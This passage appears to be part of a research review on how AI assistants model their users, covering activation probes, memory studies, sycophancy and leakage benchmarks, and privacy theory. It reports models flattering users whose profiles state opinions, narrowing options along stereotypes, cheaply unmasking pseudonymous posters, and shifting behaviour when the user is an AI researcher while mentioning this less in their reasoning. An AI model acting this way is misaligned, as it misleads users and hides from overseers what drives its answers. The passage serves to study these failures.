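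The agents used clues that a person would recognise and could have followed up in a few hours, and Lermen and colleagues do not argue that the agents outdid a skilled investigator. But the agents did lower the cost. At the reported prices, trying to identify 10,000 accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000, while the same number of manual investigations would keep a team busy for years. People who post under a pseudonym have mostly relied on identification taking too much work to be worthwhile.

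Someone who uses an assistant under their own name is already identified. The risk of being identified applies to people in transcripts that a company or researcher shares after removing the names, as in the case of the scientists. Whether identifying them violates their privacy depends on the norms under which they spoke as well as on whether it is possible.

### Reading the user model inside the network

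These tests all ask a model to guess, but in ordinary use an assistant's answers may depend on assumptions that it never states. The reasoning that many models now write before they answer might reveal these assumptions, but it is becoming less informative. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models the same tasks while changing the supposed user's name and email address. In one task, the model chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. Twenty-two of the 24 models stated lower confidence when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, than when the user was an ordinary person.

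Such shifts were small, typically a few percentage points, and did not grow steadily in newer models. But most newer models mentioned the user's identity less often in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30% of its reasoning and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, in 64%. The latest Claude and GPT models mentioned it in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

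Researchers have therefore looked for the user model in the network itself. As a model processes a message, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using conversations in which they already know, for example, whether the user is a man or a woman. If the probe then predicts gender correctly in new conversations, the activations contain information about gender, and the weights describe a direction in which the activations shift from one gender to the other. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, report such directions for key user attributes in several chatbots. The method needs access to the activations, so outsiders can use it only on models whose parameters are public.

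*Language Models Model Us* summarises an earlier study, from 2024, in which the same group showed people such readings on a dashboard while they chatted. The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which a language model played users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. The best probes were between 94% and 98% accurate on conversations of that kind. When 19 real people used the dashboard, the readings were about 55% accurate at the start of a chat, averaged across traits, and rose to about 80% as the users wrote more.

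Participants could also correct the dashboard. If they changed a wrong age, for example, the software altered the model's activations so that it answered as if the user were the age entered. Unlike editing a saved memory, this changes assumptions that the assistant never wrote down. But the study had only 19 participants, and seeing the readings may have changed how they wrote.

Probes may also do well on artificial conversations for the wrong reasons. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages to which they had added an explicit cue about the user. On similar messages, the probes for Llama 3.1 scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect. On real conversations, where they had to predict what the model would answer about the user, they scored 0.43. A probe can evidently learn to detect a sentence like "I'm a woman" without learning how the network represents a woman who never mentions her gender.

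Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tried to get around this by looking at what a model does. They start with a conversation and add a question whose answer depends on who the user is. If the model answers "Where can I renew my driver's licence?" with the address of an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They call this a revealed belief. Even a mistaken belief can be the right thing to measure, because it shapes the model's answers.

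The next step is to train a second model, called a decoder, to find these beliefs in the activations. The technique comes from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), who trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. Choi and colleagues used instructions to give a model information about its user, such as how often the person exercises, and kept up to about 109,000 examples in which the model's answers fitted that description. They then trained the decoder to answer questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", giving it only the activations from the user's own question so that it could not copy the instructions. Unlike a probe, which reads one trait chosen in advance, a decoder can in principle answer questions about traits it has never been trained on.

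On real conversations with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. Both figures are low for a question with two common answers. But the decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which suggests that many of its errors correctly reflected the model's mistaken beliefs. With the 70-billion version, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time, while direct questions got the right answer 26% of the time or less. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. However, two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger one may have declined to guess more often.

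A model's inference about a user is also easier to read than to change without affecting others. Holmov and colleagues compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and fed them to a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first. Editing those numbers changed Llama 3.1's inference about a chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% when they edited the raw activations. But it also changed the model's answers about the other traits 37% of the time on average. A user who corrected their income on a dashboard that worked this way might unknowingly change the assistant's inferences about their education or politics too.

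A similar complication arises when several cues appear together. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. A signal in the activations correlated with how much the model's recommendations changed, at up to 0.87. The signals from different cues largely combined as Bayes' rule would suggest, but the changes in the recommendations did not simply add up. So even a perfect reading of the user model would not be enough to predict the recommendations.

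*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror that would let users ask what a system has inferred about them over months of conversations, switch an inference off, and compare the system's answers with and without it. None of the main assistants' memory pages offers anything like this. The tool is a design idea, and it would require much better interpretability methods than current ones.

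### Beliefs, trust and vulnerabilities

Most of these experiments measured demographics, which are probably not what a manipulator would most want to know. Knowing that a man is 58 and went to university is little help in predicting whether he would fall for an investment scam. It would be more useful to know that he expects the banks to collapse or tends to trust anyone who sounds like an engineer. *Language Models Model Us* makes the same point, and tested demographics only because datasets were available that matched people's writing with their demographic details.

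True answers about the rest are harder to collect. People can state their age on a form, but they can't reliably report how gullible they are, and their mood or level of trust may change during a conversation. Eight of the 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues studied were of this kind, including the user's emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user wanted the truth or only confirmation. But they measured what the models assumed about these attributes, not whether the assumptions were correct.

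The assumptions also seem crude. For four of the eight traits (trust in AI, tolerance of its mistakes, friendliness and good intentions), the directions in the activations were almost the same, with an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical. These small models apparently represented little more than whether the user was broadly well disposed towards them, and hardly distinguished users who distrusted AI from users with bad intentions. This may be partly because about half the data consisted of prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. A larger model trained on ordinary conversations might separate the two groups.

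There is some evidence that newer models do well on traits beyond demographics. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what GPT-5.2 produced about users from their conversations. About 86% of its outputs about interests and 83% of those about lifestyle and behaviour received a high score, compared with 67% for current residence and 45% for family composition. In the Reddit study, by contrast, relationship status was among the easiest traits to guess. A possible explanation is that people talk to an assistant about what they are doing and what they want, but seldom mention who they live with. The percentages seem to come from small groups (45.45%, the unrounded figure for family composition, is five out of eleven), so they could change a good deal in a larger study.

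Vulnerabilities are different from interests and habits. But an assistant may not need to infer a user's vulnerabilities, because people state them. In the study by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT's saved memories included one user's loneliness and another's fear of failure.

*Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that assistants keep explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals, intentions, emotions and knowledge, and revise them as evidence comes in. For example, someone who asks about the same mortgage four times might be anxious, comparing offers or helping a parent. A system that kept all three explanations open would be less likely to treat the person as anxious on little evidence. Written hypotheses would also be easier for the user to check than the model's activations, but they would give anyone who wanted to exploit the user a clear description of how that person thinks.

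*Language Models Model Us* suggests measuring a model's understanding of a user by how well it predicts the user's words, which does not require a list of traits. Researchers could calculate this from the probabilities the model gave to each word the user went on to write. The measure is flawed because a user who only asks for help with spreadsheets would be highly predictable, even though the model would have learned almost nothing about that person's fears or beliefs. To find out whether better prediction gives a model more influence over users, researchers would also have to test how well it could persuade the same people.

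## When a user profile improves an answer and when it distorts it

A model that infers a lot about a user can still give them a worse answer than a model with no information about them. It may bring up an irrelevant detail, leave out options the user would have liked, or tell the user they are right when they aren't. Researchers need a standard for what makes an answer better before they can judge whether a user model has improved it.

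Helpfulness is how well an answer serves what the user is trying to do, and satisfaction is how pleased the user is with it. The two usually go together, but a man who asks whether his business plan is sound may be delighted to hear that it is, then lose his savings on it a year later. A rating collected straight after the conversation would record only the delight. Ratings are a fair measure of helpfulness when users can judge the result, as with a playlist, and a poor one when they asked because they couldn't.

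### What a personal fact is worth

The value of a personal fact is the improvement in the answer that it makes possible:

value of a fact = quality of the best answer with it − quality of the best answer without it

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks what to take for a headache. Ibuprofen is fine for most people, but together with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding. An assistant that knows about the warfarin can suggest paracetamol, which is usually safer, so this fact could keep the user out of hospital. Knowing about the warfarin doesn't help if the same user asks for 17 × 24, because the answer is 408 whatever medicines they take.

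The value of a stored fact also depends on how good the answer could be without it. An assistant that knows nothing about the user can still warn that people on blood thinners should avoid ibuprofen, or ask what else the user takes. Either would provide much of the benefit without a stored health record. Memory helps most when the user would skip the warning or wouldn't think to mention the drug.

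A useless fact about the user can make a language model's answers slightly less accurate, even in arithmetic, because the model doesn't always ignore it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a user profile to questions from tests of school maths, common sense and general knowledge, where the right answer is the same for everybody. Accuracy fell by up to 4.3% in the three models they report.

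### User studies of memory

Few studies have compared an assistant that has memory with the same assistant without it, and most of those measured satisfaction. The largest is a five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues. They randomly assigned each participant to an assistant with no personal information, one with summaries of earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a survey they had filled in. Participants rated both personalised assistants as knowing much more about them, but not as more useful, competent or appropriate. This may be partly because users explain most of the background themselves in a 20-minute conversation about a friendship, so memory has little to add.

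On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from either of the personalised assistants. The researchers suggest that an assistant may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone before they have built any rapport. That can't explain the result for the group with conversation summaries, because there were no earlier conversations to summarise yet. That group's assistant differed from the ordinary one only in being told to personalise, so the instructions alone apparently put people off.

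*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested how much memory an assistant needs. For four months, 40 people talked to an AI diary companion, and each session used one of seven memory set-ups chosen at random. The simplest gave the model a summary of past conversations, and the fullest added the complete record. On standard memory tests, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary to 70.1% with the full record, but users' satisfaction hardly changed. Every set-up included the summary, so the study shows only that users got no visible benefit from memory beyond the summary.

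One reason is that the model rarely used what it could recall. In one session, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model had the full record in its prompt, but it replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and named none of the musicians. It listed them when the researchers asked directly who the musicians were. Across 72 moments when users brought up the past, the model with the full record answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts but used only 7.9% of those facts in its replies.

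That result came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and stronger models did better. Given only the summary, GPT-4.1-mini showed that it remembered the topic in 23.6% of these moments, and GPT-5.5 did so in 53.4%. Recognising that a remark refers to an earlier conversation is part of selectivity, and the more capable model was clearly better at it here.

Timing seems to matter too. Satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher in sessions where the model followed up on a user's reference to the past, and about half a standard deviation lower where it raised an old topic at a bad moment. But the first estimate comes from 48 sessions and the second from only 8, and the researchers did not control when the model recalled something, so other differences between the sessions could explain both results.

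Other studies suggest that people notice memory more readily than they benefit from it. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 60 adults a chatbot for managing stress. Both versions remembered past conversations, and one also remembered data on sleep, heart rate and activity from a ring the user wore. Of the people with the ring, 44.4% praised the personalisation, compared with 14.3% of the others. Stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Assignment was also not random. It depended partly on which flyer people had answered, and one flyer offered the chance to try a smart ring. In *M2HRI* (2026), a small study of robots with and without long-term memory, people thought the robots with memory were far more aware of their preferences, but the gain in how natural the conversation felt was much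 smaller.

Studies that compare pairs of answers have produced mixed results. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help unprompted, participants preferred the personalised response 62% of the time, often because it suited the moment or asked before acting. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators who could see the user's profile preferred the answer written without it in 54.8% of comparisons. Users classed as expressive preferred the personalised answer 62.8% of the time, compared with 39.5% for those classed as silent. Most models also wrote shorter answers when they had a profile, and those that shortened their answers the most tended to lose the most comparisons, so length may have been part of the problem.

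### Memories that don't belong in the answer

User studies can show whether people liked an answer, but a user may not notice that a memory has slanted it. Researchers therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 samples, each with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user and a new question from that user. Of these, 200 test for cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer to which it is irrelevant. Only the user sees the answer, so these samples measure its quality, not disclosure to other people. One common mistake was to apply the user's traits to someone else they were asking about.

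Another 200 samples test for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user in ways that make the answer less accurate or balanced. In these samples, the memories include details such as a strong opinion or a claim to expertise, and the question calls for an objective answer. In the last 100, the model needs the memories to answer well. Another AI model judged the answers.

Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage, 97.8% for sycophancy (the abstract gives 97%) and 16.5% for samples where memory was useful. For leakage and sycophancy, a model failed a sample if any one of three answers was bad. The table shows four of the models, and its figures in brackets count only one answer.

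| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% (7%) | 88% (69.5%) | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% (33.5%) | 100% (95.5%) | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% (6.5%) | 87.5% (76%) | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% (1.5%) | 59% (36%) | 23% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 misused memories about equally often, but GPT-4o failed to make full use of helpful ones in 53% of cases and Claude in 2%. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Claude in all three columns. GPT-5.2 misused memories least but also made less use of helpful ones than Claude, so the choice between them depends on how much someone minds each kind of mistake.

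Models that missed more helpful memories showed only a weak tendency to misuse fewer of the others. The correlation between the two failures was −0.38 for leakage and −0.25 for sycophancy, and with 18 models, chance could easily produce correlations of that size. The difference between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that a company can reduce one kind of failure without increasing the other much.

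The failure rates are much higher than a user should expect. To make the samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote combinations of memories and questions, and a search program tried them on three other models, then varied the ones that caused the worst failures. For leakage and sycophancy, the researchers then kept only the samples that also caused failures in a further set of models, and human reviewers removed any that seemed unnatural. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary conversations. The figures are also higher because a sample counts as failed if even one of three answers is bad. With a single answer, the medians are 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy.

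The AI judge also made mistakes. In a check of 52 leakage answers, it flagged about a quarter more failures than a human annotator did. The ranking of models is probably still sound, because people who compared answers from eight of the models ranked those models in much the same order.

Two control experiments support the claim that the memories caused the failures. Without memories, the sycophancy rate averaged about 30% across five models. When the researchers replaced the memories with those of another randomly chosen user, the rate fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, depending on the model. The models were responding to particular beliefs in the memories, not just to personal text in the prompt.

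### Irrelevant details and missing options

PersistBench gives every model a list of memories, so it can't separate the effects of different parts of a user model. Wang and colleagues designed PRISK to separate them. They tested 13 models with no personal information, with a profile, with retrieved past conversations, and with both. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, job, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

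| Information supplied | Leaving out irrelevant details | Including useful options | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Past conversations | 95.4 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Both | 54.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |

The first column measures irrelevant personalisation. For example, when a user asked how gross domestic product differs from gross national product, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it correctly, then added that the user, as a retired police officer, might like to compare GDP to crime statistics. Another user asked for a plain explanation of a balance sheet and also got advice about new parenthood, money worries and lost sleep.

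A model without a profile has no personal details to mention, so the score of 99.9 was almost guaranteed and the fall to 50.9 is less dramatic than it looks. The test also used only questions for which the user's background was irrelevant, so it could show harm from a profile but no benefit. It added the profile to the user's own message, whereas PersistBench put the memories in the application's instructions. A user who states their job and health before asking a question may seem to want an answer that takes both into account.

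Retrieved conversations did far less damage here, probably because the system first decided whether a question needed them. A profile that is always in the prompt gives the model many more chances to mention something irrelevant.

The second column concerns preference narrowing, which means leaving out useful options because they don't match the user's profile. This matters more than a clumsy remark about police work, because users can't see what an assistant left out. Wang and colleagues asked 100 open questions on behalf of 50 invented people. For each question, they combined the suggestions from all the answers into one list and had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each person. On average, people received 81% of the suggestions marked useful to them when the assistant had no profile, and 44% when it had one.

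When asked about ways to earn extra money, models tailored their suggestions to the user's profile, steering people aged 22 or under towards online surveys and other small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. They were less likely to suggest consulting to people in poor physical health, although it pays better and can often be done from home. The researchers compared 42 options across many attributes, so some of the statistically significant differences may be due to chance. But the pattern matches familiar stereotypes, as one would expect from models trained on human writing.

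A shorter list isn't always worse, since a user with one free evening a week might prefer five suitable ideas to thirteen. The measure is meant to allow for this by counting only options that are useful to that person, but it relies on a language model to label which ones are useful. For one question, the model labelled all 13 options as useful to each of the five people whose results the paper lists, so an answer that picked the best five would have scored only 38%. Annotators agreed with the labels 84% of the time on average, though one agreed only 71%.

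### Telling users they are right

Profiles had the largest effect on sycophancy, the third column of the PRISK table. In these tests, the profile contained an opinion, such as a preference for one school of philosophy over another, and the user then asked a neutral question about a philosopher. GPT-5.4 told a user who disliked German Idealism that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog". The model introduced this criticism as probably the main point given the user's preference, so a user who loved Hegel would presumably have received a different assessment. This is a problem even though plenty of philosophers would agree with the criticism and the answer also acknowledged Hegel's importance.

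Some answers cited a user's troubles in support of the user's opinions. One profile described a student who preferred holism to reductionism and was worried about a parent's addiction. Asked about the philosopher Patricia Churchland, Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought up the addiction as a real-world example of why holistic thinking matters, and told the student that their instincts and experience were "pointing in the same direction". The answer was meant kindly, but it used a family crisis to argue for a philosophical view.

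To check that the opinions were causing the slant, Wang and colleagues reversed them, so that a user who had favoured A over B now favoured B over A. The answer switched sides in 94.8% of cases. The models' tendency to side with the user did not depend much on who the user was. The researchers took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three-quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy.

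The users' conversation histories in PRISK were invented. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten, so an answer that found no fault with the poster counted as sycophantic.

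Without information about a user, the rate of such answers ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile drawn from the student's conversations raised the rate by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The researchers generated the profiles themselves with a simple method, so the memory systems of commercial assistants may behave differently.

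The full conversations raised the rate much less for the first three models, by 12, 2 and 4 points, although they contained everything in the profile and more. Unlike the conversations, the profile came with an instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself, which would also fit the first-day result in the relationship-advice trial. How accurately a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. Some models even became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student, which raised the rate for Llama 4 Scout by 15 points. Part of what looks like sycophancy towards a particular user may therefore be a general effect of long prompts.

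Accurate inference did matter when the subject was politics. The students read explanations of policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, some written with their conversations in the prompt and some without. They rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views and how well the model had guessed those views. Including the conversations made no significant difference on average. But when the model had guessed a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were closer to the student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, than when it had made no guess. The test covered only two models, and the effect was modest. Still, the result is direct evidence that better attribute inference can lead to more sycophancy, since a model needs information about someone's views to tailor its answers to them.

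### Whether larger models resist better

PRISK includes several models of different sizes from the same companies, so it offers some evidence on whether greater capability helps. The table gives scores for resisting sycophancy, and higher is again better.

| Model | No personal information | Profile | Profile and past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.3 | 26.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 36.6 | 36.4 |
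| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 99.8 | 38.0 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.8 | 59.5 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With a profile alone, larger Qwen3 models generally resisted its influence better, apart from a small dip at 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse than the smaller models from the same companies. A plausible explanation is that stronger models are better at seeing how an opinion relates to a question, and use it unless their training discourages this. A small Qwen3 model may slant its answer clumsily or miss the connection.

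The other columns make both patterns less certain. When the models had past conversations as well as the profile, which is the closest setup to how commercial assistants work, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini scored almost the same, and the trend among the Qwen3 models disappeared. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had low scores even without personal information, when they couldn't have known the user's opinion. The judge did know it, and may have counted an answer as sycophantic when it happened to agree with the user. Adding the profile to that starting point lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 62 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 54, but Pro's score was then close to zero and could hardly have fallen further.

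The paper's text also contradicts its table in two places. It describes Qwen3 models as improving "monotonically" with size at leaving out irrelevant details, but the scores are 46.8, 55.5, 53.0 and 60.0, with a dip at 14 billion parameters. It also attributes to Gemini 2.5 Flash a fall in sycophancy resistance from 55.1 to 0.9, but those figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither mistake changes the averages, but the second makes Flash look far worse than it was and hides the gap between the two models.

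Neither size nor reasoning reliably makes a model better at judging when to leave a fact out, and the company that trained the model seems to matter at least as much. In PersistBench, size made little difference to sycophancy in the Llama and GPT-OSS families. The larger GPT-OSS model leaked more irrelevant memories than the smaller one, while the two Llama models leaked at similar rates. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 leaked less than the ordinary version (49.5% against 61.5%), but the reasoning version of Qwen3 leaked more (91% against 76%). Newer models sometimes do better. GPT-5.2, for example, outperformed GPT-4o on all three measures.

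### Whether users want the adaptation

A defender of personalisation could reply that the benchmarks count good service as a fault. Someone who has told their assistant that they are a pragmatist may want to know what a pragmatist would make of Hegel. A vegetarian doesn't mind when a list of restaurants leaves out steakhouses. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument, and say that whether a change in behaviour is good or bad depends on the assistant's purpose. Warmth that is out of place in a definition of GDP may be welcome in an app for lonely people. Jain and colleagues likewise think that reflecting a user's perspective may help with personal advice, but consider it inappropriate in political discussion.

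PRISK's own ratings give the reply some support. Annotators scored the usefulness of answers from 1 to 5. In the test of irrelevant details, the average rose from 3.1 without personal information to 3.6 with a profile and past conversations, even though the answers contained far more irrelevant material. In the sycophancy test, the average hardly changed, from 3.9 to 3.8. When the share of useful options fell by half, the rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.3.

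A high rate of reversal in the reversal experiment is a fault only when the changed fact shouldn't affect the answer. If a user's profile changed from "allergic to nuts" to "loves nuts", a good assistant would change its recipes, and that wouldn't be sycophancy. An allergy, a budget or a goal changes which answer is best for the user. An opinion about Hegel doesn't change how important Hegel was, although it could reasonably change which books the assistant recommends next. Similarly, a young person's lack of experience is a reason to put consulting lower on a list of side jobs, but their age alone is no reason to leave it out.

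The usefulness ratings can't settle whether a profile improves or distorts an answer, because they measure something close to satisfaction. The annotators were rating answers to invented people and had nothing at stake. Someone who reads five ideas for extra income can't tell that a better one is missing. A person who asks "Was I wrong?" and hears "no" may rate the answer highly, then carry on a quarrel that an apology would have ended. This user wanted reassurance but would have been better served by criticism, and a profile that helps the model predict the wish for reassurance makes it easier to leave out the criticism.

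A better test would ask people to compare the personalised answer with the ordinary one, and ask them again some weeks later, once they had acted on the advice. The students in the study by Jain and colleagues did compare pairs of political explanations, and in 48% of pairs they thought one was closer to their views than the other. But they were judging how well each explanation matched their politics, so the study doesn't show which one they would have preferred.

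## When the use of personal information violates privacy

An assistant can violate a user's privacy even when it uses a personal fact accurately and helpfully. Suppose a woman asks an assistant, over a few weeks, whether she can eat soft cheese, what helps with nausea and which exercises are safe for a sore back. The assistant infers that she is pregnant. It stops suggesting wine with dinner and recommends gentler walks, but doesn't mention the pregnancy to her or anyone else. Whether it has violated her privacy depends on what privacy is.

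### Three accounts of privacy

On the secrecy account, people have privacy as long as others don't know the facts they want to hide. By this standard, the woman still has her privacy, at least if no employee of the company reads her chats. But the account has trouble with facts that are secret only from some people. If she has told her doctor and her sister, the pregnancy is no longer simply a secret, yet she would still have good reason to object if the assistant told her boss.

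On the control account, which the American scholar Alan Westin made influential in the 1960s, privacy is the power to decide who has information about you and what they do with it. The woman did not choose to disclose a pregnancy when she asked about cheese, and she can't correct or delete an inference she doesn't know about. On this account, the assistant therefore violated her privacy even though it told nobody. But the account seems too broad, because a pharmacist who heard the same three questions would draw the same conclusion, and few people would think the pharmacist had done anything wrong.

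The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a third account, contextual integrity, in 2004. It treats privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether a flow is appropriate depends on the type of information, the social setting, the recipient and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's landlord.

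On this account, whether the assistant violates privacy depends on how it uses its inference. The woman asked about cheese because she wanted advice that suited her, so leaving out the wine fits her purpose. If the assistant used the same inference to leave demanding jobs out of a job search, it would carry a health fact into a setting where the norms, and in many countries the law, keep it out. The woman probably thinks of her health questions and her job search as separate, so moving a fact from one to the other is a flow in the sense that matters to her, though a critic could object that nothing has flowed because the same program gave both answers.

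A more serious weakness of contextual integrity is that it relies on existing norms, and people have not had AI assistants for long enough to agree on norms for them. Different privacy norms apply to pharmacists, secretaries and search engines, and an assistant does some of the work of each.

Most researchers who test assistants for privacy use contextual integrity. An assistant that writes letters for people has to disclose some facts about them. Under the secrecy account, each disclosure would be a loss of privacy, and under the control account, the assistant would have to keep asking for permission. Under contextual integrity, the assistant can include a diagnosis in a letter to a doctor but not in a letter to a landlord, and a useful assistant has to make that distinction.

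### Who learns the fact

The company that runs the assistant stores the woman's questions. This may do her no harm for years, until a court demands the records or the company changes its advertising policy.

An assistant can also reveal an inference to the user herself. For example, congratulating her on a pregnancy it has inferred could hurt her badly if she has just had a miscarriage or hasn't realised she is pregnant. No information leaves the conversation, so nothing is wrong under the secrecy account. The harm is closer to tactlessness or to the feeling of being watched.

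People can lose a job or a home when personal information reaches a third party, such as an employer, an insurer or a relative, and nobody can make the recipient forget it. This can happen even when the assistant tells no one. If wine disappears from a shopping list that the woman shares with her flatmates, one of them may guess why.

### When users accept an inference

Monteiro and colleagues studied exposure to the provider and to the user by showing people what a model could infer about them. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history, uses a language model to draw further conclusions from those facts, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 conclusions about themselves, about 12 each. Participants chose half of these because they stood out, and the software chose the other half, which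 it rated most sensitive.

Participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort with an inference was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were least comfortable with inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7, compared with 3.2 for intrusive but unsurprising ones. One participant responded "Oh, my God, it knows" to the inference that she might be socially isolated. She did not dispute it, but she hadn't expected anyone could work it out from what she had typed.

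Whether people accepted an inference depended on more than its accuracy. In 22 cases they were uncomfortable with an inference they considered wrong, such as a trait the software had taken from a job advertisement the user had pasted in. In 15 cases they were uncomfortable with one they considered right, often because it concerned something emotional or an identity that could expose them to discrimination. Participants also considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences of little use. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

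The recipient made the largest difference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Even the nine participants with the strongest general concern about privacy averaged 3.56 for the company's own use. Several explained that they had chosen to deal with the company and got something in return, which wasn't true of advertisers. The survey always paired the same recipient with the same purpose, so it can't show whether people objected to who used the inference or to what they used it for.

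These results fit contextual integrity better than the other two accounts. If privacy depended on secrecy, the company's knowledge would have bothered people more than it did. If it depended on control, they would have objected to nearly all the inferences, since they had approved none in advance. The participants seem to have judged a use by whether it matched their reason for typing the message. For the pregnant user, this suggests that many people would accept better food advice. But one participant found it creepier for an assistant to change how it talked to her without saying so than to show her visible recommendations.

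The study had only eighteen participants, all in the United States and most of them young and familiar with AI, so it can't establish general norms. They had also agreed to let the researchers' software read their chat histories, which people with the strongest objections would probably have refused. The researchers' tool made the inferences, so ChatGPT itself may make different ones.

### Personalised answers that feel like surveillance

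As part of a test of 19 models on synthetic app records, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how comfortable each personalised answer would leave the user, from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning no offence. GPT-5.1 took off the most points for labelling the user, as in "You frequently travel alone", fewer for reciting records that the answer didn't need, and the fewest for lecturing.

One example answer earned full marks for personalisation, but it shows why privacy needs a separate score. A traveller asks for boarding advice. The assistant warns about taking aerosols through security, and mentions that the traveller bought sunscreen spray at the airport at 6:18 that morning. It also guesses from a booking for a child-themed hotel room that there are children in the party. The warning is useful, but the time of the purchase adds little, and many people would find it unnerving.

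Models with higher personalisation scores tended to have lower privacy scores, partly because a model that ignores the records can't recite them. Of the ten models that scored above 3 for personalisation, six also scored above 3 for privacy and four scored below. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same personalisation scores (3.83 and 3.90), but one scored above 3 for privacy and the other below. A model can evidently use a fact to choose its advice without mentioning it.

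These scores are an AI judge's estimate of how people would feel. Human annotators agreed with the judge's ranking of answers for privacy 71% of the time, on a sample of 40. The method also rewards an assistant more for not mentioning a sensitive inference than for not making or using it, so an assistant that inferred a pregnancy and changed its recommendations without saying so would receive full marks.

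### Facts that reach the wrong person

Most privacy benchmarks test what an assistant discloses to third parties. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models an average of 147 remembered facts about each of ten invented people. It asked them to write roughly 46 messages on each person's behalf, such as a loan application or a letter negotiating a lease. A typical message needed about 7 of the facts and should have left out about 84. The researchers ignored the rest, which were debatable.

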